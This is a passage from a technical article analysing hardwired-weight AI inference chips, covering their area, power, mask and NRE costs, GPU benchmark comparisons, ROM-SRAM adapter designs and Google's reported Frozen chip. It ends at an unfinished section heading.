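Each complete chip measures 827 square millimetres and uses 308 watts:

| Part of the chip | Area (mm²) | Power (W) |
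|---|---|---|
| Hardwired neurons | 573 | 77 |
| SRAM, mainly for the KV cache | 136 | 86 |
| Connections to HBM | 52 | 63 |
| Links to the other chips | 38 | 50 |
| Arithmetic for attention and other steps | 28 | 33 |

The neurons take up 69% of the area but use 25% of the power, because the experts a token does not need stay idle. The 16 chips cover 13,232 square millimetres in total and hold about 9 million weights per square millimetre. This is slightly fewer than in the HC1, although TSMC makes the HC1 in an older process.

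The estimated area of the neurons may still be too small. At 138 million transistors per square millimetre, it would hold about 1.27 trillion transistors across all 16 chips, or 10 to 11 per weight. Counting how many wires in a set carry a one takes nearly as many one-bit adders as there are wires, and a standard one-bit adder has 24 to 28 transistors. Unusually compact adders and a dense layout could close some of this gap, and a test chip would show whether the estimate holds. If the neurons need twice the estimated area, the model will no longer fit on 16 chips, and every extra chip needs ten masks of its own.

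### How a token passes through the system

The chips form a grid of four rows and four columns, and each has direct links to the others in its row and column. Every chip holds 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. The router, a matrix that chooses the experts for each token, has only about 0.01% of the weights, so each chip has its own copy. Splitting it would have saved almost no space and slowed the system. The larger attention matrices are divided among the chips. For an attention step, each chip in a column multiplies a quarter of the 2,880 inputs by its own weights, and the four chips then add their partial results.

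Unlike the HC1, each chip also has HBM beside it. The HBM holds any part of the KV cache that does not fit in the chip's 320 megabytes of SRAM, so the design can handle much longer texts. It also holds the embedding tables, which list the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

Every layer has its own neurons, so all 36 layers can work at once on tokens from different users. Liu and colleagues also divide the work within each layer into six stages, which allows up to 36 × 6 = 216 tokens in the system at a time. One token finishes every 4 microseconds, giving the reported speed of 249,960 tokens per second.

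That speed is the total across 216 users. Each gets about 1,157 tokens per second, because a user can have only one token of an answer in the system at a time. A user who has the machine alone gets no more, because the other 215 places stay empty.

A prompt's tokens can fill many places at once, but each one still takes up a place in every stage, so the limit of about 250,000 tokens per second covers prompts and answers together. GPUs process prompts far more efficiently than answers, which affects any comparison with the hardwired design.

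### What the first chips and new weights would cost

In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues attribute $64.6 million of the $184 million NRE to masks, compared with $480 million for 16 complete sets. The other $119.4 million pays for wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, software and services. Of the $44.3 million for a re-spin, $36.9 million pays for 160 new masks, at about $230,000 each.

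In the second version, Liu and colleagues estimate the NRE at $59.46 million to $123.5 million. The lower figure is less than the masks alone cost in the first version, so they must have assumed cheaper masks. If the cost of a re-spin fell in proportion, it would be roughly $14 million to $30 million.

The first version also has estimates for other models:

| Model | Weights | Estimated NRE, first version |
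|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | $184 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The first row is believable because Taalas spent $30 million developing a chip for a model of the same size. For the largest models, most of the money goes on masks that hold weights, which the operator must buy again for every re-spin. Kimi K2 would need about 133 chips at 7.5 billion weights per chip. Each chip's ten masks cost $2.3 million at the first version's price, so new weights would cost about $310 million in masks alone. The cost of correcting a model therefore grows almost in proportion to its size.

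A re-spin also works only if the corrected model has the same structure. A version of gpt-oss-120B retrained to refuse dangerous requests more often would meet this condition. A successor with more layers or larger matrices would probably need a new base design at the full price. Liu and colleagues leave support for such changes to future work.

They also leave adapters to future work, so the only writable weights in the published design that could help correct the fixed ones are the embedding tables in the HBM, which contain about 1% of the model's weights or less. An operator could use these tables for prompt tuning, which puts a few artificial tokens with trained values before every prompt. This can steer the model's behaviour to some extent.

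Error correction is on the same list. A broken connection in a hardwired neuron effectively changes a weight, and an operator cannot reload the correct value as they could on a GPU. Liu and colleagues plan to test each packaged chip before assembling the system, which would catch manufacturing defects. If a chip fails later, the operator needs a spare containing the same part of the model, so a full set of spares has 16 different chips.

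### An unusually slow GPU

Liu and colleagues measured 45 tokens per second on an H100 and 2,940 on Cerebras's public service. By these figures, the hardwired system produces 5,555 times as many tokens per second as the H100 and 85 times as many as Cerebras's processor.

The cost comparison depends on the same 45 tokens per second. The first version compares a rack of eight hardwired systems with a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three years:

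| | Eight hardwired systems | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 2.0 million | 450,000 |
| Chips, including NRE | $184 million | $300 million |
| Servers, networking and building | $2 million | $185 million |
| Electricity | $0.2 million | $45 million |
| Total without new weights | $186 million | $530 million |
| Total with two re-spins | $275 million | $530 million |

The rack produces 4.44 times as many tokens as the H100s for about a third of the money, so each dollar buys 12.65 times as many tokens, or 8.57 times as many if the weights are replaced every year. These figures assume that each H100 produces 45 tokens per second. The advantage would disappear if each produced 570, or 390 with yearly updates.

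Even at 45 tokens per second, the result depends on using all eight systems. Liu and colleagues also write that a single system would be enough for today's busiest services. An operator that needs only one still pays nearly all of the NRE, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.6 times, or 1.1 times with yearly updates.

Liu and colleagues say they tuned each system for its highest throughput, but the H100's 45 tokens per second is slow even for one user. Each token uses about 5 billion of the model's weights, or roughly 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, which limits it to about 1,300 tokens per second for one user. Real systems never reach this limit, but 45 is only 3.5% of it.

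Immature software is one likely reason, since Liu and colleagues submitted the paper on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI released the model. They ran the model with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for language models. NVIDIA's *Running a High Performance GPT-OSS-120B Inference Server with TensorRT-LLM* covers the H200 and the newer Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA promises a separate guide for the H100. Unlike Blackwell GPUs, the H100 also has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

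Batch size matters even more. Liu and colleagues compare the hardwired system's total output for 216 users with what looks like an H100's speed for one user. vLLM describes the trade-off between speed per user and total output per GPU as a curve, and the comparison is in effect between opposite ends of such a curve.

### Better measurements

Other groups have since measured the same model with many users. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) tested an H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory. With prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, a single user received 190 tokens per second. With 128 users, each received about 21 tokens per second, for a total of 2,668.

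The best figures for the H100 itself come from *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that repeats its tests as the software improves. Between March and May 2026, an H100 reached 8,973 tokens per second while giving each user 50, and its highest result was 10,284. These totals include both prompts, which had about 8,000 tokens, and answers, which had about 1,000. The H100 therefore processed about 8,000 prompt tokens and generated about 1,000 answer tokens each second. The answer tokens alone are still 22 times Liu and colleagues' figure. SemiAnalysis found the H200 only 7 to 11% faster on this model, so Signal65's results with many users should roughly hold for the H100.

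Newer GPUs are much faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives 38,497 tokens per second for AMD's GPU in the same test at the same speed per user.

| GPU and test | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per GPU | GPUs needed to match one hardwired system |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Liu and colleagues | 45, probably one user | 45, answers | 5,555 |
| H200, Signal65 | 190, one user | 190, answers | 1,316 |
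| H200, Signal65 | 21 | 2,668, answers | 94 |
| H200, same test | 21 | 21,032, prompts and answers | 12 |
| H100, SemiAnalysis | 50 | 8,973, prompts and answers | 28 |
| MI355X, SemiAnalysis | 50 | 38,497, prompts and answers | 6.5 |
| GB200, SemiAnalysis | 113 | 42,816, prompts and answers | 5.8 |

The last column divides 249,960 by the GPU's result. The same number applies to prompts and answers because the hardwired system handles both at the same rate. If anything, the comparison with SemiAnalysis's tests favours the hardwired system, since Liu and colleagues simulated texts of only about 2,000 tokens, and longer texts take more work.

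One hardwired system therefore does the work of 6 to 94 GPUs, depending on the GPU and on how much of the work is reading prompts. When OpenAI released the model, NVIDIA announced up to 1.5 million tokens per second for the gpt-oss family on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, as much as six hardwired systems. That figure may come from the family's smaller model, but it is a better baseline than one user on one H100, which is far below what a data centre can do.

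The advantage per square millimetre shrinks in the same way. In the first version of the paper, a hardwired chip produces about 340 times as many tokens per square millimetre as an H100. The ratio is 1.7 with SemiAnalysis's measurement, and about 6 with Signal65's result for generating answers alone. Fixing the weights saves chip area, but batching on the GPU removes most of the difference.

The energy comparison is similar. The paper reports 36 tokens per joule for the hardwired system, 1,047 times as many as for the H100. Signal65 measured 680 watts for its H200 with 128 users, excluding the rest of the server. That works out to about 31 tokens per joule counting prompts and answers, or 4 counting only answers. With only its chips counted, the hardwired system would process about 51 tokens per joule. It would be 1.6 times as efficient as the H200 in work that consists mostly of processing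 prompts, and up to 13 times as efficient in generating text. A service whose users ask short questions and get long answers would still save a lot of energy.

### How much demand the design needs

In the second version of the paper, Liu and colleagues claim a larger economic advantage over H100 clusters of the size OpenAI uses, 41.7 to 80.4 times with yearly updates. The NRE fell by at most two thirds, which cannot explain an increase this large, so they have probably also spread it over more systems. They still report that the hardwired system is 5,555 times as fast as the GPU, so the GPU baseline is still 45 tokens per second. The low end of the new advantage would disappear if an H100 produced about 1,900 tokens per second, and the high end would disappear at about 3,600.

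Signal65's 2,668 answer tokens per second fall within this range, so the two kinds of hardware would cost about the same for generating text. In SemiAnalysis's test, which includes long prompts, the H100 would be 2.5 to 5 times cheaper than the hardwired design.

An operator that runs enough systems can still recover the NRE. In SemiAnalysis's test, one hardwired system does the work of 28 H100s, which cost about $860,000 over three years at SemiAnalysis's lowest price of $1.17 per GPU per hour. The first version of the paper implies about $280,000 for one system's share of servers, building and electricity. Each system then saves about $580,000, so recovering the second version's NRE would take roughly 100 to 210 systems. They would replace between 2,900 and 6,000 H100s, all running gpt-oss-120B around the clock for three years, although few models stay in heavy use that long. The true number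 would be higher because this estimate leaves out the cost of making the additional chips and any re-spins.

Large AI companies run single models on thousands of GPUs, so this much demand is possible. But they can also buy newer GPUs. In the same test, SemiAnalysis puts the MI355X at $0.011 per million tokens. The hardwired system's servers, building and electricity alone would cost about $0.012 per million tokens, so for this kind of work it would never recover its NRE, however many systems the operator bought.

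The design does better on speed per user, and none of the GPUs in these tests comes close to its 1,157 tokens per second. When SemiAnalysis raised the H100's speed to 200 tokens per second per user, its total throughput fell from 8,973 to 2,558 tokens per second. A customer who needs a long answer quickly might pay much more per token for the hardwired system. Cerebras is a stronger competitor than the GPUs. Liu and colleagues report 2,940 tokens per second from Cerebras's public service, which is probably the speed of a single request. That is about two and a half times the hardwired system's speed per user, and the operator can replace the weights on a Cerebras processor.

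## Research chips that mix read-only and writable weights

Liu and colleagues left adapters to future work, but other groups have designed chips that use them. Since 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have been putting most of a network in ROM and a small part in writable SRAM, so that the owner can retrain that part for a new task. They started with image recognition, where networks have millions of weights rather than billions. Other groups have since applied the idea to language models on phones and robots.

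### Three ways to divide an image network

The image networks in these designs are convolutional, meaning that each layer moves small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. The results form a set of maps, called channels, which the next layer takes as input. A designer can add writable weights alongside whole layers, use writable switches to turn off channels, or make part of every weight in a kernel writable.

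YOLoC, the earliest of these designs, works on whole layers. A second path beside each fixed layer calculates a correction. *FSDB* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels, or 36,864 weights in ROM. On the second path, a small ROM layer reduces the 64 channels to 16, a writable 3-by-3 layer processes those 16, and another ROM layer expands them to 64 again. The chip then adds the outputs of the two paths. The writable layer has 2,304 weights, or 5.6% of the total for both paths. LoRA corrects language models in much the same way.

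Chen, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *YOLoC*, compared the design with an all-SRAM chip of the same area. The design was 14.8 times as energy-efficient on an object-detection network and 4.8 times as efficient on ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11.7 million weights. Detection accuracy changed by between −0.5% and +0.2%. The saving comes from not fetching weights from DRAM, since the arithmetic uses about as much energy in both designs.

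The correction works only for similar tasks. *A review on ROM-SRAM hybrid compute-in-memory architecture* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with a ResNet-18 whose fixed weights were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. YOLoC could adapt it to CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in 10 categories, with almost no loss, but could not adapt it to recognising emotions in faces (the FER2013 dataset) or to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

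Hidden-ROM, from the same group, changes the connections instead. Each writable bit is a switch that connects one or more ROM weights to their input or cuts them off. The ROM weights can be random numbers, because training only selects which ones to keep. The same block of ROM can therefore act as several layers in turn, with a different set of switches for each, and a chip designed for ResNet-18 can run the much deeper ResNet-101. The writable share is 11% of the bits if each switch controls one 8-bit weight, and 1.4% if it controls a whole 3-by-3 kernel.

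According to Du and colleagues, this is enough for the face dataset but not for ImageNet. Yu and colleagues report that Hidden-ROM reaches 57.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-18, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary network. With ResNet-50, it reaches 70.4%, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary network.

Yu and colleagues' own design, FSDB, divides each weight. Three bits in ROM hold a number m from 0 to 7, and two bits in SRAM determine how the chip reads it:

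| Sign bit | Shift bit | Weight | Example with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | m | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | m − 4 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 8m | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 8(m − 8) | −40 |

Retraining can therefore choose among four widely spaced values for each weight. To save SRAM, several weights can share one pair of writable bits. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, froze the ROM bits and retrained the rest for three other datasets:

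| Weights per pair of writable bits | Writable share of the bits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in SRAM | 100% | 96.25% | 82.38% | 75.47% |
| 1 | 40% | 96.18% | 82.51% | 75.38% |
| 4 | 14% | 96.11% | 82.24% | 75.23% |
| 16 | 4% | 95.93% | 81.42% | 74.87% |

These shares exclude the first and last layers, which stay fully writable but hold well under 1% of the weights on these tasks. With 4% of the bits in the other layers writable, the network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. ROM bits from the ResNet-18 also work in networks with a different structure. With new sign and shift bits, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 each came within 1.7 points of their normal ImageNet accuracy.

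| Design | Writable part | Writable share | Density at 28 nm (megabits/mm²) | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLoC | A correction beside each layer | Under 10% | 2.62 | Good on similar images, fails on faces and ImageNet |
| Hidden-ROM | Switches that cut off channels | About 1% to 11% | 2.86 | Good on faces, loses about 13 points on ImageNet |
| FSDB | Two bits of each weight, or shared between weights | 4% to 40% | 40.2 | Loses up to 1 point, including on faces |

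The accuracy column favours FSDB because its fixed bits came from a network trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied than CIFAR-100, the dataset YOLoC started from. YOLoC might also have reached adequate accuracy on the face dataset if it had started from ImageNet.

The densities are not fully comparable either. Yu and colleagues compress the ROM but count the weights at their uncompressed size. YOLoC is 13 times as dense as the SRAM design that Du and colleagues compare it with, which holds 0.20 megabits per square millimetre, but only 2.4 times as dense as a digital SRAM design that Yu and colleagues list at 1.07.

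YOLoC and FSDB are simulations based on finished layouts. Yin and colleagues had a 65-nanometre chip manufactured, which they describe in *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros*, and used it to demonstrate ROM-based transfer to new tasks. The chip holds 2 megabits, or about 260,000 8-bit weights. ResNet-18 would need about 45 blocks of this size, and Llama 3.1 8B about 31,000.

### Language models on phones and robots

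Most designs for language models use LoRA adapters. The Tsinghua group used them in a 28-nanometre design whose ROM holds about 15 megabits per square millimetre, according to Du and colleagues. *BitROM* lists the same design at 8.9 megabits per square millimetre, probably because its figure covers the whole block. If so, the writable memory and supporting circuits reduce the density by about 40%.

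Three newer designs aim to hold a complete language model. None of them has been through a factory:

| | *ROMA* | *BitROM* | TOM, from Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 65 nm | 7 nm |
| Models | Llama 3 8B or Llama 3.2 3B | Falcon3, 1 to 10 billion weights | BitNet, 2 billion weights |
| Bits per weight | 2 or 4 | 1.58 | 1.58, stored as 2 |
| ROM density (megabytes/mm²) | About 6 | 0.62 | 15.0 |
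| Adapter | Rank 16 to 64, 8-bit | Rank 16, 6-bit | Three-valued weights |
| Stage reached | Circuits synthesised and simulated | Layout simulated | Circuits simulated, ROM blocks laid out |

ROMA is the largest, at 504 square millimetres. Guan and colleagues point out that this is about five times the size of the main processor in an iPhone 15 Pro. ROMA has 1.86 gigabytes of ROM. It stores Llama 3 8B at 2 bits per weight, plus 18 bits for the scale and zero point of each group of 128 weights, for an average of 2.14 bits per weight. At that average, the matrices in the model's 32 layers fill the ROM. This appears to leave no room there for the embedding tables, although *ROMA* describes the whole model as being on the chip.

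The adapter and the KV cache share ROMA's SRAM, so a larger adapter leaves less room for text. In one test with Llama 3.2 3B and a rank-16 adapter, 64 megabytes of SRAM held 736 tokens and 256 megabytes held 3,808. The extra 192 megabytes held 3,072 more tokens, so each token takes 64 kilobytes. At this rate, 736 tokens take 46 megabytes, which leaves 18 for the adapter. A rank-64 adapter is four times as large and needs 72 megabytes, which matches the paper's result that a chip with 64 megabytes could then hold no tokens. The designers chose 304 megabytes of SRAM to avoid this problem. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 lengthened the time to process a prompt by less than 5%.

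TOM, the smallest of the complete chips, measures 56.9 square millimetres. Its 37.5 megabytes of SRAM make up 7% of the memory but take up 24% of the area. A cache of 1,024 tokens fills this SRAM, so an adapter has to displace some of those tokens. A rank-16 adapter on every matrix in BitNet's layers would have about 21.6 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it would displace about 140 tokens.

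ROM also saves power because, unlike SRAM, it keeps its contents when switched off. TOM powers only the layer it is using and the next one, which reduces its simulated power from 25.8 watts to 5.3.

Guan and colleagues expect manufacturers to replace the ROM about once a year and owners to update the adapters in between. They also want adapters to correct errors in the base model, but they measured only how much time, area and power the adapters need. *BitROM* tested whether adapters improve a model's answers.

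### Which matrices need an adapter

Each layer of these language models has seven weight matrices. Four belong to attention: query, key, value and output. The other three, called gate, up and down, form the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *BitROM* tried adapters on different combinations in Falcon3-7B, using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one:

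| Matrices with a rank-16 adapter | Added weights | Exactly correct answers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.80% | 32.52 |
| Query, key, gate and up | 0.37% | 3.87% | 33.05 |
| Down | 0.16% | 8.04% | 37.97 |
| Output and down | 0.19% | 11.23% | 40.37 |
| Value, output and down | 0.22% | 12.13% | 40.84 |
| All seven | 0.59% | 13.61% | 41.67 |

Where adapters are placed matters more than how many weights they add. Adapters on the value, output and down matrices achieve 85% of the full improvement in exact answers with little more than a third of the weights, while those on the query, key, gate and up matrices add the second-largest number of weights and produce almost no improvement. This result comes from one model and one task, so a designer should repeat the test before deciding how much SRAM to include.

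The adapted model still answers only about one question in eight exactly right. *BitROM* calls the adaptation sufficient for a range of tasks, but the other results are more modest. On DROP, a harder reading test, the same model's F1 score rose from 10.76 to 15.09. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fell only from 15.10 to 14.84. The adapters help, but these tests don't show that they can make a weak base model good.

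*BitROM* also gives the area of a 1-billion-weight model in a 14-nanometre process as 16.71 square centimetres, about twice the reticle limit. The unit is almost certainly a slip for square millimetres. Falcon3-1B's layer matrices have about 1.13 billion weights, which would take up 360 square millimetres at the design's 65-nanometre density. Scaling both dimensions by 14/65 reduces that area to 16.7 square millimetres.

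Even the corrected figure is probably too low, since real ROM shrinks much less than process names suggest. In the standard ROM blocks that Guan and colleagues list, density rises 12-fold from 65 to 7 nanometres, whereas shrinking in proportion to the process names would give 86-fold. Yu and colleagues found that the density of ROM with several bits per cell rises only threefold from 65 to 28 nanometres, because of its wiring layout rules. If BitROM shrank at the same rate as standard ROM, its 1-billion-weight model would need roughly 50 square millimetres at 14 nanometres, which would still fit in a phone.

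### Circuits made for particular weights

TOM stores weights densely because its design software fits the circuit to their values. A standard ROM block has a place for every bit, whether it is 0 or 1. Guan and colleagues instead describe the stored data as a logic function that takes an address and returns the weights, and the software builds the smallest circuit it can find for that function. A bit that is always 0 needs no transistors, and weights with similar patterns can share transistors. In a small example, this reduces the transistor count from 64 to 28.

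They also encoded the weights to produce as many 0 bits as possible. A weight of 0 becomes 00, +1 becomes 01 and −1 becomes 10. About 40% of BitNet's weights are 0, so 70% of the bits are 0. The resulting density is 15.0 megabytes per square millimetre, about 3.5 times that of a standard ROM block in the same process.

The same principle works for much smaller networks. *HASICs* (Chakraborty, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, describes chips for networks small enough for sensors and other embedded devices. It compares them with the Arm Cortex-M33, a low-power processor core that runs such networks as software. Chips with circuits designed for each network's structure took up less than 4 times the area of the core on average, and less than 2 times when the circuits were also designed for the network's weights. Both figures are upper limits, so the area saved by designing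 for the weights can only be estimated, at roughly half. With the design techniques combined, running a network took over 99% less time and energy than on the core.

Most of the gain in speed and energy probably comes from building circuits for the specific network, since even a chip that fixes only the architecture avoids running a program step by step. Fixing the weights too mainly reduces the chip's area. For a sensor that costs a few dollars and never changes its task, halving the area could justify fixing the weights.

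Designs like these are expensive to update, however. Du and colleagues expect new ROM weights to need only a few new metal masks, as in Taalas's chip. This works when the transistors are the same for every model. In TOM and in Chakraborty's designs with known weights, the weights determine which transistors the chip has, so a new model would change most of the layers and require close to a full set of masks rather than two. A set for TOM's 7-nanometre process would cost less than the $30 million that Liu and colleagues estimate for 5 nanometres, but a yearly update would still be affordable only for a product that sells in very large numbers.

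A new model might not fit in the same area. TOM's ROM holds 25.3 megabytes per square millimetre when 95% of the bits are 0, but only 14.2 when 65% are. If retraining turns many zero weights into non-zero ones, the circuit grows. FSDB has the same weakness, because its ROM is also compressed logic.

Two designs avoid masks by replacing the ROM with resistive memory, which stores each value as an electrical resistance and keeps it without power. In *PRIMAL* (2026), the operator writes the base model into this memory once, after the chip has left the factory, and puts the adapters in SRAM. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) uses the same division, and the chip can use the SRAM for other data when no adapter is loaded. The operator can write a different base model later in both designs, so neither is a fixed-weight chip.

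Yu and colleagues list immature manufacturing, limited endurance and high write energy as problems with resistive memory. Both designs also calculate with analogue signals in this memory, and *BitROM* argues that language models are too sensitive to small errors for analogue calculation to work well in area-saving ROM designs. The same concern applies to resistive memory because its cells vary, whereas ROM with digital arithmetic gives the same result on every chip.

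### How much of a chip an adapter takes up

For a fixed-weight chip, the designer has to decide before fabrication how large an adapter the chip can hold. The cost is easy to calculate. For a matrix with n inputs and m outputs, the two small matrices of a rank-r adapter have r × (n + m) weights in total. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter weights per unit of rank |
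|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Total | | | 81,920 |

At rank 16, one layer needs 16 × 81,920 = 1.31 million adapter weights, and the model's 32 layers need 41.9 million. Each weight has 8 bits and each bit takes six transistors, so the adapter takes 41.9 million × 48 = 2.01 billion transistors. That is 3.8% of a chip with 53 billion transistors, the number in the HC1. The cost grows in direct proportion to the rank:

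| Rank | Adapter weights | Transistors for storage | Share of 53 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.0 million | 1.0 billion | 1.9% |
| 16 | 41.9 million | 2.0 billion | 3.8% |
| 32 | 83.9 million | 4.0 billion | 7.6% |
| 64 | 168 million | 8.1 billion | 15.2% |
| 128 | 336 million | 16.1 billion | 30.4% |
| 256 | 671 million | 32.2 billion | 60.8% |

At rank 256, the adapter has 8% as many weights as the model, but storing them takes most of the transistors. Each 8-bit adapter weight takes 48 transistors, compared with one for each fixed weight if Bajic's claim about the HC1 is right.

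The adapter's share of the chip's area is smaller than its share of the transistors, because SRAM packs its transistors tightly. TOM's SRAM holds about 2.7 megabytes per square millimetre. At that density, the rank-16 adapter would occupy about 15 square millimetres, or 1.9% of a chip the size of the HC1. The adapter also needs ordinary multipliers, since its weights can change, but a few thousand can process those weights in turn.

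*BitROM*'s results suggest a version that needs fewer transistors. At rank 16, adapters on only the value, output and down matrices would have 16.3 million weights. At 6 bits each, these weights would take 0.59 billion transistors, or 1.1% of the chip. A designer could raise the rank of these adapters to about 55 before they needed as many transistors as the 8-bit, rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices.

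In a chip without HBM, the adapter takes up SRAM that the KV cache could use, as it does in ROMA. One token of Llama 3.1 8B's 16-bit cache takes up as much SRAM as about 131,000 8-bit adapter weights. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer therefore displaces 320 tokens, and a rank-128 adapter displaces 2,560, which is more tokens than the HC1 used in its speed test.

These figures are for one adapter, but storing a separate rank-16 adapter for each of ten customers would take 38% of the chip's transistors. Keeping the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copying each one to the chip when needed would use fewer transistors. Over a 32-gigabyte-per-second link, copying a 42-megabyte adapter takes about 1.3 milliseconds, enough time for the HC1 to generate about 22 tokens.

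## Google's Frozen project and the service life of a model

Guan and colleagues expect manufacturers to replace the read-only weights in their phone chip about once a year. Google reportedly considered fixed weights for its Gemini models and dropped the idea because the chips would have become outdated too quickly. Whether fixed weights are worth their cost depends mainly on how many chips an operator needs for one model and how long it uses them.

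### What the press has reported

Almost everything known about the project comes from one article in The Information, *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models*, published on 20 July 2026. It cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the project. Other outlets' reports mostly summarise that article, so they add little confirmation.

Google has not confirmed the Frozen project, but it did not deny it in a statement to CNBC. It said that its teams are constantly experimenting and that "not every project moves into production", according to Quartz (2026).

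The idea came from Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. His first design would have built Gemini's weights into the chip, limiting each chip to one version of Gemini. James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, also describes an earlier version of the chip with built-in weights.

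The current design, Frozen v2, would build parts of Gemini's structure into the circuits but still load its weights, which makes it a fixed-architecture chip. Google could install a corrected Gemini on it from a file if the new version kept the same basic structure. The engineers have not decided how much to hardwire. Reuters' *Google plans new chip to run Gemini models more efficiently* uses the term "model information" for what they will hardwire, which could conceivably include a few of the weights.

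Google plans to deploy the chip alongside its TPUs, in smaller numbers, in 2028 at the earliest. Quartz reports that Google treats the project as exploratory for now. Google is pursuing it because it is so short of computing capacity that Google Cloud has turned away customers.

Employees working on the chip predict that it will produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. The Information does not specify whether that means the TPUs of 2026 or those on sale when Frozen v2 arrives. If the comparison is with the 2026 TPUs, and TPU efficiency doubles by 2028, the advantage shrinks to 3 to 5 times.

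### How Frozen v2 might save energy

The savings would come from doing fewer calculations and moving data less. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) suggests that the chip will use operator fusion, which combines several steps of a model into one. A chip built for a known sequence of steps can pass each result straight to the next step, whereas a general accelerator may write it to memory and read it back.

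The chip still has to read the weights. *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects it to use on-chip SRAM, with limited production in 2027 and larger volumes in 2028. Using SRAM could let Google do without CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its HBM on a shared base. SRAM is writable, so Morgan Stanley's expectation is consistent with a chip whose weights can be replaced, although Zafar compares the design with Taalas's approach.

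Keeping all the weights in SRAM would take a lot of silicon. TSMC's newest SRAM holds about 4.8 megabytes per square millimetre. If it covered half of an 800-square-millimetre chip, it would hold 1.9 gigabytes, or 3.8 billion 4-bit weights. Google has not published Gemini's size, but a model with one trillion weights would need about 260 such chips, compared with 50 at the density Taalas plans for the HC2. However, Google could reuse the 260 chips for several versions of the model.

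AMD took a different view of fixed weights. Seventeen days after the Frozen story, AMD (2026) announced its agreement to buy Taalas. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD is also buying Taalas's process for turning a model into a chip in two months, just as AI agents are making chip design cheaper. If new chips are quick and cheap enough to make, it matters less that each one soon becomes outdated.

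### Calculating the cost per token

For a fixed-weight chip, the cost of a million tokens is:

cost = (N ÷ V + U + E × L) ÷ (31.5 × T × u × L)

N is the NRE for one model, V the number of chips made, U the cost of one installed chip, E its yearly electricity cost and L its years in service. T is the number of tokens per second at full load, and u is utilisation, the share of that capacity the operator uses. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the denominator is the chip's lifetime output in millions of tokens.

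About 63 chips the size of the HC1, at 815 square millimetres each, fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC does not publish its prices, but Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, estimated the price of a 7-nanometre wafer at about $9,300. The calculation below uses $10,000.

At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die this large has an average of 0.815 defects, and the share with none is e^(−0.815), or 44%. That leaves 28 good dies, at about $360 each. GPU makers raise yields by switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the chip. The maker of a fixed-weight chip can't switch off part of the model, but it could build in spare rows of ROM or accept a few wrong weights.

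| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | $2 million | Two masks at Liu and colleagues' average price, plus an assumed $1.1 million for design and testing |
| U | $3,000 | $360 for the die, the rest assumed for packaging, the card and a share of the server |
| E | $219 | 250 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| T | 17,000 | Taalas's speed for a single user; total output could be higher |
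| u | 50% | Assumed |

Each chip then produces 268 billion tokens a year. The next table gives the cost in US cents per million tokens, first for a new model on an existing base design and then for a model that has to pay for the whole $30 million that Taalas spent on developing the HC1:

| Chips made | N = $2 million, 1 year | N = $2 million, 3 years | N = $30 million, 1 year | N = $30 million, 3 years |
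|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 113 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 2.3 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.49 |

Production volume matters most up to a few thousand chips. Beyond that, the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost per chip is so small that making more chips hardly lowers the cost, and the years in service matter most.

### When a fixed-weight chip beats a GPU

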